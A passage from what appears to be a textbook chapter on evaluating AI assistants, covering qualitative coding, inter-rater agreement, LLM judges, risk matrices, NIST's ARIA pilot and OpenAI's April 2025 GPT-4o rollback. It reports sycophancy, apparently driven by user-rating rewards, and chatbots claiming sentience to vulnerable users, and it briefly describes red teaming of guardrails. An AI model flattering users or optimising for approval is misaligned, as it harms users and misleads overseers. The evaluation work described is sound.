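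The analysis then needs a codebook, a list of labels (codes) with a definition of each and examples of what fits and what doesn't. One code might be "reads a conditional answer as a refusal". It would apply to a user who sees "you may not qualify" and closes the window, but not to one who stops because the phone rings.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used this process in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* to study the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, many of them members of a support group. Five researchers read samples of the logs and listed themes, which the team combined with signs of delusion from clinical questionnaires. They cut the initial 53 codes to 28 and gave each one up to 12 positive and negative examples with reasons. The final list includes messages in which the chatbot describes itself as sentient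 (21.2% of all its messages) and messages in which either side declares romantic interest, which someone listing chatbot harms without reading the logs could easily have missed.

At least two people should code the same transcripts independently, then compare results, discuss each disagreement and rewrite the definitions that caused it. They should calculate their agreement from the original codes, because they will tend to agree after the discussion. Moore and colleagues went through three rounds of this. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so they had a language model apply the finished codebook and compared its labels with their own on 560 messages.

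The next step is to look for contrary cases, which don't fit the explanation so far. If the agency thinks the words "may not qualify" make people give up, it should look for people who read those words and carried on. Perhaps all of them had claimed benefits before, in which case the wording is only part of the problem. Moore and colleagues' sample can't provide this check, because they left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They found markers of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, but ordinary conversations might contain just as many. The researchers note that their codes aren't unique to delusional conversations.

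Evaluators can stop collecting material when it adds no new themes, a point that researchers call saturation. If the agency's last four sessions produce no new codes, another probably won't either, as long as the participant resembles the earlier ones. Twelve sessions with fluent English speakers can reach saturation without revealing any problems caused by limited English.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

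Two reviewers judge 100 dialogues from the invented assistant. They agree that 20 are harmful and 60 are harmless. Only the first reviewer calls another 10 harmful, and only the second calls the remaining 10 harmful. They agree on 80 dialogues, so their raw agreement is 80%.

Some of this agreement would happen by luck. Each reviewer calls 30% of the dialogues harmful. If they gave out those verdicts at random, both would say "harmful" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say "harmless" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers cover:

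kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but the boundaries are arbitrary.

Similar levels of raw agreement can correspond to quite different kappas. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, reports 79% agreement between a language model and legal experts, with a kappa of 0.59. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models sorted grading criteria into three types. Their raw agreement was 80%, but their kappa, calculated with a version for more than two raters, was only 0.43 because one type was so common that 65% agreement would be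 expected by chance.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens when harms are rare. Suppose both reviewers call 2 dialogues harmful and 88 harmless, and each reviewer alone flags 5 of the remaining 10. Raw agreement rises to 90%, while kappa falls to 0.23. Some researchers consider kappa misleading in such cases, and *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports Gwet's AC1, an alternative, alongside it. Here AC1 would be 0.89. But the agency cares most about the harmful dialogues, and the reviewers agreed on only 2 of the 12 that at least one of them flagged. The low kappa reflects this disagreement, unlike AC1, so the agency should publish the four counts (2, 88, 5 and 5) along with any summary.

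### When experts disagree

Low agreement may be due to the concept being rated rather than careless raters. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same 60 AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the person and 0.40 for "endorse". These estimates are rough because there were so few replies, but carelessness would presumably have lowered agreement on both.

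The direction of the disagreements can also help explain them. The reviewers disagreed on 20 of the agency's 100 dialogues, 10 in each direction, which could be due to slips on both sides. If all 20 had been in the same direction, kappa would have been almost the same (0.55), but one reviewer would clearly have been applying a stricter standard.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found an extreme case of disagreement between expert raters. They chose three psychiatrists with different specialities and outlooks. After a 90-minute practice session, each psychiatrist rated the same 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, scoring every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences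 between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Mistakes would matter most in replies on suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, and the psychiatrists disagreed more about these than about replies on attention disorders.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", or how clearly a reply conveys the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 replies that a more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4. This pattern is too regular to be the result of carelessness. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said that a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their marks would give those 163 replies a 3, which neither psychiatrist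 would defend.

Jafari and colleagues call this conflict irreducible and advise evaluators to preserve such disagreements. That seems right about the values involved, but less so about the measurement. An evaluator could replace "boundaries" with two yes/no questions: does the reply include a reminder that it comes from an AI, and does it include a suggestion to seek professional help? The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about whether the reminder is necessary, but an organisation can settle that openly as a matter of policy, whereas averaging their ratings would have hidden the disagreement.

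Reviewers sometimes disagree because they lack information. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations in which doctors mark whether an AI's replies meet written criteria. Doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty had no effect, perhaps because doctors can agree on how a reply should handle an open question. Evaluators can therefore reduce disagreement by giving reviewers fuller cases, but only a little, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation and most of the rest remained unexplained.

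### Rubrics and language models as judges

A rubric is a written scoring guide that breaks a judgement into separate criteria and describes what earns each mark. For example, *BenGER* (2026) scores answers to German legal problems on ten criteria, including whether the answer reaches the correct result, identifies all the issues and uses the right terms. A language model applies the rubric without being told who wrote the answer. The researchers compare its marks with those of human graders, run it three times to check whether it gives the same marks, and try five other models in its place.

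Evaluators call a model in this role a judge, and its main attraction is its low cost. In one of the studies below, nearly 130,000 verdicts cost $237. How often judges agree with people depends on the task. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites agreement of over 80% for general chat, while *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which judges agreed with experts only about two thirds of the time on tasks that need expert knowledge. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89% agreement (kappa 0.76) on 664 rubric items, though the human annotators were two of the paper's authors. For comparison, doctors agree with each other 55% to 75% of the time on HealthBench, and a model agrees with doctors about as often.

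Judges also have biases that people share less or not at all:

- **Position.** When a judge compares two answers, the order can change the verdict. Evaluators can run each pair both ways round and count only the verdicts that stay the same.
- **Length.** *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference, results ran from +0.44 (Llama 3.3, which favoured length) to −0.12 (Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favoured brevity). In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges rated how wordy replies were, and their ratings followed the raw length closely (a correlation of 0.87). People's ratings followed it much less (0.44), presumably because a long reply isn't wordy if it needs the space.
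- **Self-preference.** *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of text and images tended to give their own outputs higher scores. *Judging the Judges* found a more mixed picture, but using a judge from a different developer is a cheap precaution.

Many teams use several judges and treat agreement among them as a sign of quality. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this using five recent models from three companies as judges. Where the judges disagreed most about a criterion, one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote it for clarity. On a set of news summaries, the rewriting increased the judges' agreement with each other (by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa) but not with human experts. On two other datasets, it had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. Judges can share a misreading, so a panel needs to be checked against human verdicts, just as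 a single judge does.

Judges are more reliable at ranking systems than at scoring single answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three judges scored 32 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but agreed much less on scores for individual answers (0.72). *EvidenceAgentBench* also cites a wellness benchmark on which replacing the judge shifted the pass rates of three out of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points.

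This matters a lot when the limit is 2%. Suppose a version of the invented assistant wrongly refuses 4 of 400 eligible people, or 1%. A judge finds all 4 but also flags 8 good answers by mistake. It classifies 98% of the answers correctly, better than any judge above, but it reports 12 refusals, or 3%, so the version fails. The agency can avoid this by having staff read every answer the judge flags, as well as the sample of passed answers they already check. It should also name the exact judge model in its test plan.

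Comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with human ones can mislead if the humans had to choose between two defensible answers. For example, a person and an LLM judge might both accept either "yes" or "no" as a reasonable answer to whether a comment is toxic. If the person then picks "yes" and the judge picks "no", the judge appears to be wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The model selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for such cases. They propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

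### Whether the findings are only anecdotes

Three of the agency's twelve claimants misread an answer. A manager could rightly object that these are just a few stories if anyone concluded that 25% of users misread it, because the agency deliberately invited people who were likely to struggle. Similarly, Moore and colleagues found that 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, but they studied 19 volunteers who had come to harm, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common such thinking is among chatbot users.

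But three cases are enough to show that the failure happens, and even one would have disproved a claim that it never does. The recordings also show the person reading the first line, seeing "may not" and stopping before the link to the form. The agency can act on that without knowing the percentage, since moving the link takes almost no work.

The limits come from how evaluators choose cases and how many they examine, not from reading them. In the medical study, Bean and colleagues picked 30 conversations at random within each combination of model and scenario. The first message was incomplete in 16 of them, which suggests that this happened in roughly 36% to 70% of the study's conversations. Small samples are even weaker evidence that a problem is absent. If a failure affects 22% of users, there is a one in twenty chance that none of 12 randomly chosen users will experience it.

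### Risk matrices

Before launch, an organisation often has to rate how likely a risk is without any data. Many use a risk matrix, a table of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". These ratings often decide which risks get a metric first, so a wrong rating can lead to weeks of testing for the wrong risks.

Suppose the invented agency rates likelihood as high if a mistake affects at least 100 people a month, and severity as high if each of them loses at least £500. A risk is high overall if both ratings are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

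| Mistake | People a month | Loss per person | Matrix rating | Total monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline for an appeal | 5 | £600 | Medium | £3,000 |
| No mention of a top-up payment | 90 | £400 | Low | £36,000 |

The matrix puts the appeal deadline first, although the missing top-up costs claimants twelve times as much. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such reversals follow from the way matrices work. Each category covers a wide range, so two very different risks can get the same rating, and a small difference across a boundary can change the rating when a large one within a category does not. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. If frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare, the matrix can do worse than ranking them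 at random.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of Cox's based on a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Another leaks 10 pounds once a week. The second machine gets the higher rating, even though it loses less fuel, because each leak is larger. Krisper concludes that organisations should abandon matrices and use estimated ranges and probabilities instead.

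Others defend risk matrices for rough sorting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends using a matrix as a "coarse sift" early in a project, to show which risks need closer analysis. It accepts that the risk within a single cell can vary by a factor of 100, and says nobody should use a matrix to check whether a system meets a numerical target. It also warns that experts who know the matrix may lower their estimates to avoid a high rating, and that splitting one risk into two makes each half look smaller.

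Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on twelve infections spread by blood transfusion. Severe infections were much rarer than mild ones, the situation Cox warned about. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix ranked "low" and "medium" infections correctly against each other, and errors appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections to fill gaps in the data. They advise organisations to keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

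The ratings are reasonable for a coarse sift of a register with a hundred entries, most of them trivial. For the ten or twenty that might deserve a metric, the agency can estimate how many people would be affected and how much each would lose, then multiply the two. These estimates will be guesses, as the ratings were, but they are often good enough. Even if the agency had underestimated the loss from the wrong deadline by a factor of three and overestimated the loss from the missing top-up by as much, the top-up would still come first, at £12,000 to £9,000.

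## Combining qualitative and quantitative results

The invented benefits agency has two results that seem to conflict. Version B of its assistant wrongly refused none of the 400 eligible people in the test enquiries, but 3 of the 12 claimants whom staff watched misread an answer.

Both results can be true, because the enquiries test what the assistant writes and the sessions test how people interpret it. But the agency has to make one decision about the launch, and how well it can combine the results depends partly on which it collects first.

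### Three ways to order the work

An evaluator who doesn't yet know how a system fails can start with interviews, observation or open-ended red teaming, and then count the failures they find. Moore and colleagues, for example, built their codebook from chat logs before they counted anything.

The invented agency's sessions turned up the misreading of "you may not qualify". To find out how much it matters, suppose staff search version B's 400 answers to eligible people and find the phrase in 60 of them (15%). They then show such an answer to 200 new volunteers, and 36 (18%) say they would give up. The assistant hears from about 2,000 eligible people a month, so the estimate is

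2,000 × 0.15 × 0.18 = 54 people a month

who abandon a claim after a correct answer. Allowing for chance in the 18% alone, the figure could be anywhere from 38 to 70. The agency once feared losing 48 people a month to wrong refusals, so this problem may be just as large, and no count of wrong refusals would have revealed it.

The volunteers have to be new, since the agency picked the original twelve as people likely to struggle and only thought of the question because of what they did.

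An evaluator who already has a metric can also start with the numbers and then read the answers to explain a strange result, as Bean, Payne and colleagues did in their medical study. Suppose the agency runs 200 of its paired enquiries and finds 4 minor errors in the fluent versions and 14 in the versions in limited English. Staff read the 14 answers and find that in 9 cases the person had written "my house" about a rented home, so the assistant treated them as an owner and named the wrong form. The developers can fix that problem, but from the error counts alone they would have known only that something was wrong with how the assistant handles limited English.

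People can find an explanation for almost anything, including a fluke. If the agency compares 20 benefits and investigates every one whose error rate differs from the rest at the usual 5% significance level, it can expect one false lead even if the assistant handles all 20 equally well. Staff who read the answers for that benefit will probably still find a plausible cause. The agency should therefore test each explanation on new enquiries, in this case half with "my house" and half with "my rented flat". It should also read some of the correct answers to check whether "my house" is just as common there.

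A third design is to collect both kinds of evidence at the same time and compare them afterwards, which suits a launch with a deadline. It also makes it possible for the results to contradict each other, provided the people collecting one kind don't see the other early. For example, a reviewer who knows that version B had no wrong refusals may judge a doubtful answer more leniently. OpenAI and NIST have both collected evidence this way, and in both cases some of it conflicted.

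### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI had the following evidence about the model's behaviour:

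- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of tasks such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. None of the evaluations in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy.
- In a small A/B test, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
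- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy.

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and it later described this as the wrong call. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it had expected. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some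 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it judged the model partly by the same kind of user rating that had been used in training. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Someone who enjoys hearing that a bad plan is brilliant will press thumbs up in both training and testing, so the test ratings can't correct the bias in the training ratings.

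The testers' evidence was weak in a different way, because nobody else can check whether a model "feels" slightly off. OpenAI itself describes these checks as partly a matter of taste. If the testers had saved the replies that bothered them and labelled what was wrong with each, OpenAI could have counted, probably within days, how often the same problems appeared in a random sample of conversations from the A/B test.

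The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. It's hard to disagree now, but knowing the outcome makes the testers' judgement look more reliable. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it did not report in either of its two accounts how often testers had similar doubts about an update that turned out fine. If they had doubts about every update, their doubts about this one were little evidence of a problem.

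On 2 May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. Adding the tests would complete the sequence of exploring a problem qualitatively and then measuring it, although part of the exploration took place after the model had been released to the public.

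### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to combine evidence more formally through a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, ARIA 0.1, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST (2025) published the paper in November as report AI 700-2.

Each application took on one or more of three scenarios, and each scenario stands in for a more serious risk.

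| Scenario | Task | Failure to look for | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | A spoiler | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet | A forbidden ingredient | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Help to plan a trip | An invented place or an impossible route | False information stated with confidence |

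In each scenario, an application could violate its guardrails (the rules about what it may share) by either releasing something prohibited or withholding something permitted. It therefore couldn't pass by refusing every request.

The stand-ins make the tests safe and easy to repeat, but it isn't obvious that they show how a model would handle the real risks. Developers may well have trained a model to protect medical records but not television plots, in which case a leaked spoiler wouldn't reveal much about whether the model would leak records. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, recognise this problem and plan to examine it in every round of evaluation.

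NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used a fixed script, with three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. One of the meal prompts was about how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for a person with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to break the guardrails, for instance by getting the application to give a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people had a warm-up conversation on a topic of their choice, then used the applications for ordinary purposes.

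Both groups then filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated the information on seven-point scales such as "inaccurate" to "accurate". They also said whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, and explained their answers in their own words. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took, and described their strategy.

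Meanwhile, seven annotators read 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations. Under the design by Schwartz and colleagues, the annotators weren't told which level a dialogue came from, though they could often guess because an attack is easy to recognise. The evaluators kept the questionnaire answers apart from the annotation, as this parallel design requires, so that the testers' opinions wouldn't influence the annotators.

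Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, explains in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that red teaming can reveal unexpected impacts, which later evaluations can focus on. ARIA could therefore also become a way to explore impacts in early rounds and count them in later ones.

### Guardrail verdicts before and after calibration

The annotators' most important question was whether the application had violated a guardrail. In the ARIA design, annotators meet regularly to discuss hard cases, and a formal review settles their differences by consensus. If they can't agree, the evaluators are supposed to record each answer separately instead of taking a majority vote. NIST reports the verdicts from before and after this calibration.

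| Did the application violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

The number of violations fell by almost three quarters, but annotators didn't necessarily change their minds about 136 of them. The first column counts individual annotators' answers, often more than one per dialogue, and the second has far fewer entries. At least 241 of the 508 dialogues have no yes-or-no verdict after calibration.

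Whether the rate of violations fell depends on the denominator. "Yes" answers barely changed as a share of all answers, from 19.2% (185 of 964) to 18.4% (49 of 267), but fell from 29.4% (185 of 630) to 18.4% as a share of yes-or-no answers. An evaluator who reports a calibrated rate should therefore also report how many dialogues dropped out and why, since the rate describes only the easy cases if the hard ones dropped out.

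Before calibration, annotators gave no clear verdict on 334 of 964 answers (35%), even though they had reference material and the scenarios were simple. An organisation that plans to have people judge guardrail violations should expect to spend a lot of time on cases that its written rules don't settle.

### The measurement tree

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The index is structured as a measurement tree, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Branching Out*. The individual answers are the leaves, and each point above them summarises the points directly below it by a stated rule, up to a single score at the top.

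For the application that did the Meal Planner task, the field-testing branch works as follows:

1. The evaluators convert every answer to the 0–10 scale and summarise the answers to each question.
2. The field testers' scores on five questions were 1.67, 2.03, 3.59, 1.67 and 3.33. The median is 2.03.
3. The annotators' scores on seven questions about the same kind of dialogue have an average of 3.56.
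4. The average of 2.03 and 3.56 is 2.80, the score for field testing.

The red teaming score, calculated in a similar way, is 3.39. Model testing has no questionnaire because no person held the conversation, so its score of 6.30 comes entirely from annotators. The evaluators then take the highest of the three scores as the overall result. Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the top level uses the maximum and the scores below it use the mean, or the median for some field-testing scores.

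NIST published trees for three applications. The last column below shows what the overall score would have been if NIST had averaged the three levels; it is not part of the index.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall (maximum) | Overall if averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
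| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Averaging the meal planner's scores to 4.16 would have hidden its poor result in model testing, because an application that scored 4.16 at every level would have the same average. Schwartz and colleagues wanted to prevent this kind of compensation, in which strength in one area conceals weakness in another.

But the maximum can also conceal changes in the lower scores. The meal planner's red-teaming score could rise from 3.39 to 6.29 without changing the overall score, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would miss how much worse the red-teaming result had become. The maximum also exaggerates risk when scores are noisy. If an application's true score were 3.00 at all three levels and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three would average about 3.85, and adding a fourth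 kind of test would raise that average further.

Compensation also returns at lower levels of the tree, where averaging lets high and low scores offset each other. In the meal planner's model testing, the score for "did not operate as claimed" was 9.00 and the score for out-of-date information was 4.24, and averaging these with three others gives 6.30. In the other two branches, an answer that could trigger an allergy has the same weight as an answer padded with useless information. NIST gave the branches equal weights in the pilot and intends to look at other weightings.

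Even the choice between mean and median can change the overall score. The field testers of the TV application gave it scores of 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0.0 for revealing spoilers. The median of these scores is 5.00, which produces the overall score of 4.29. If the mean of 3.33 were used instead, field testing would score 3.46, red teaming would become the highest of the three, and the overall score would fall to 3.55. Anyone can do this calculation because NIST published the intermediate scores along with the final one, and this transparency is probably the best argument for using a tree.

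Readers can also learn from the scores below the top level. The testers saw few spoilers but weren't satisfied, while annotators recorded guardrail violations (3.26). Since withholding permitted information counts as a violation, the application may have withheld too much. Alternatively, the testers may not have recognised spoilers, as can easily happen with a series they haven't seen. Someone would have to read the dialogues to find out.

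### Limits of the pilot

NIST warns against comparing the three applications, since each had a different task. The scores also have no uncertainty estimates, although the index drew on small samples: 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions. The meal planner's score of 6.30 is based on its short script.

The trees cover only one of the seven trustworthiness characteristics in NIST's framework, "valid and reliable", whereas the design document had envisaged four dimensions of risk for the pilot. NIST also decided which questions belonged to this characteristic after testing ended. In future rounds it wants to decide this while writing the questions, which would make it harder to choose, even unintentionally, the questions that give a tidy result.

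Some of the measures may not have worked. The scores for low-value information in red teaming were 4.69 for all three applications, and in field testing they were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Three applications with different tasks are unlikely to produce such similar amounts of low-value information, so the scores may reflect the rating scale or the annotators more than the applications. Under the ARIA design, annotators also rate this quality only in dialogues where they have already found a violation, so the scores may not describe ordinary conversations.

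Even with better data, the tree would often give no ranking. Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and rules have a partial order, in which one system ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every point in the tree. With more than thirty points, few pairs of systems will meet that condition. To rank the rest, somebody has to decide which points matter most. NIST leaves that decision to others, and it doesn't set pass limits or certify systems. Its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published on 18 September 2026, outlines the components of this kind of evaluation.

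### Rules for conflicting evidence

When quantitative and qualitative results support different launch decisions, an organisation can investigate the difference, let either kind of evidence block the launch, or combine the two in a weighted sum. It should choose its rule before it has the results, because afterwards people tend to justify whichever rule allows the decision they already wanted.

Disagreements between results are worth investigating because they usually have a cause, and the remedy depends on that cause. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap between the meal planner's model testing results and its field testers' opinions. The testers may have missed faults that annotators spotted, the application may perform poorly on isolated scripted prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. Only the first would mean that real users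 were in danger without knowing it.

Annotators answered the same five questions about the scripted dialogues and the field dialogues. Their scores average 6.30 for the script and 2.84 for the field, and the field testers' own score was 2.03. Most of the gap between script and field remains when annotators judge both sets of dialogues, so it seems to come more from the conversations than from inattentive users. The samples are small, so this is only a hint. A simple next step could be to have a few people make the eight scripted requests in their own words and see whether the application still fails.

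Investigation takes time, though, and a team keen to launch can keep investigating until it finds a harmless explanation. The organisation therefore needs to set a deadline and decide in advance what happens if nobody has explained the conflict by then.

Letting either kind of evidence block a launch, as OpenAI now does, makes sense when the two detect different faults. Suppose an organisation's counts stop 70% of bad versions and, by mistake, 10% of good ones. Its expert testers stop 50% of bad versions and 20% of good ones. If the two err independently, the rules compare as follows:

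| Rule | Bad versions stopped | Good versions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Counts alone decide | 70% | 10% |
| Testers alone decide | 50% | 20% |
| Either can block | 85% | 28% |
| Only both together can block | 35% | 2% |

If 10 of every 100 versions are bad, giving the testers a veto as well as using the counts stops 1.5 more bad versions and about 16 more good ones. The veto is worth having if a bad release does more than about 11 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. That seems likely for a change of personality in a product with hundreds of millions of users. A small firm correcting an internal search tool might reasonably decide against the veto.

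Each added veto also makes it more likely that a good version will be rejected. If ten independent checks each stop 5% of good versions by mistake, about 40% of good versions will fail at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and staff will soon look for ways round the rule. Taking the maximum, as NIST does, has the same effect as a veto once someone sets a limit on the score. With a limit of 5, the meal planner fails on its maximum of 6.30 but would pass on its average of 4.16.

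Weighting works best when both kinds of evidence concern the same outcome and a good result on one can make up for a poor result on the other. The invented agency can measure both of its problems by the number of people who lose a benefit. Its 400 tests found no wrong refusals, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 15 people a month, not all of whom would give up. The confusing wording causes an estimated 54 people a month to lose a benefit. The agency should therefore rewrite the wording before it pays for more test enquiries.

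Weighting results by sample size tends to make a large sample override a small one, even when they answer different questions. An A/B test with thousands of users precisely measures how much people like a model. If OpenAI had weighted its evidence this way, a handful of uneasy testers would have counted for almost nothing, even though nobody had asked the users whether the model was too agreeable.

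The invented agency could use each of the three rules for a different kind of finding. Any reviewer who finds an answer that might cost someone a payment can block the launch, provided they save the dialogue and a second reviewer agrees that it breaks the written definition. Complaints about length or style get a weight in the comparison between versions. A vague doubt like the one OpenAI's testers had doesn't block the launch, but staff must first read 60 randomly chosen dialogues. If the fault affects at least 5% of dialogues, the chance that none of the 60 contains it is less than 5%.

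## Why trustworthiness characteristics are hard to measure

The invented agency can compare wrong refusals with confusing wording by counting how many people lose a benefit because of each. But it has also promised the public that its assistant will be safe, fair and transparent, and these qualities have no common unit. People also disagree about what to count for some of them.

*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, gives two reasons why qualities such as explainability are harder to quantify than accuracy. Researchers have worked on them for less time, so no method is widely accepted yet. The result of a measurement also depends on what the user already knows. It is fairly easy to establish whether a diagnosis is correct, but two clinicians can read the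 same explanation and disagree about whether it is sound. More research may produce accepted methods, but users will still judge explanations differently.

The definitions in this table come from NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. The metrics are only suggestions, because NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

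| Characteristic | Meaning | Usable metrics | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it for a given time under given conditions | Error rate on realistic cases; share of tasks completed on every repeat | Conditions that the test left out |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment | Severe errors per 1,000 answers; safety rules broken per task | Dangers that nobody defined |
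| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them | Share of attacks that succeed; hours to restore service | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Accountable and transparent | People can find out what the system did, and someone answers for it | Share of decisions that staff can trace; days to correct a mistake | Whether anyone with power acts on the information |
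| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it reached an output and what the output means | Fidelity of explanations; scores on a comprehension test | Fidelity misses understanding, and comprehension misses truth |
| Privacy-enhanced | It limits intrusion and gives people control over their information | Planted records that testers extract; items of personal data stored | What other people can see or infer |
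| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It addresses concerns about equality and equity, including discrimination | Gaps between groups in error rates or precision | People who never reach the system |

### Validity, safety and security

In NIST's list, "valid" and "reliable" describe the system, not the metric, and both depend on the conditions of use. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes software that uses two motion sensors to recognise what a person is doing. If one sensor is off to save power, accuracy can fall drastically, and a test with both sensors running wouldn't reveal this. Evaluators can check for such failures by removing inputs. The invented agency could rerun its 400 enquiries with the person's income left out, and count how often the assistant asks for it instead of guessing.

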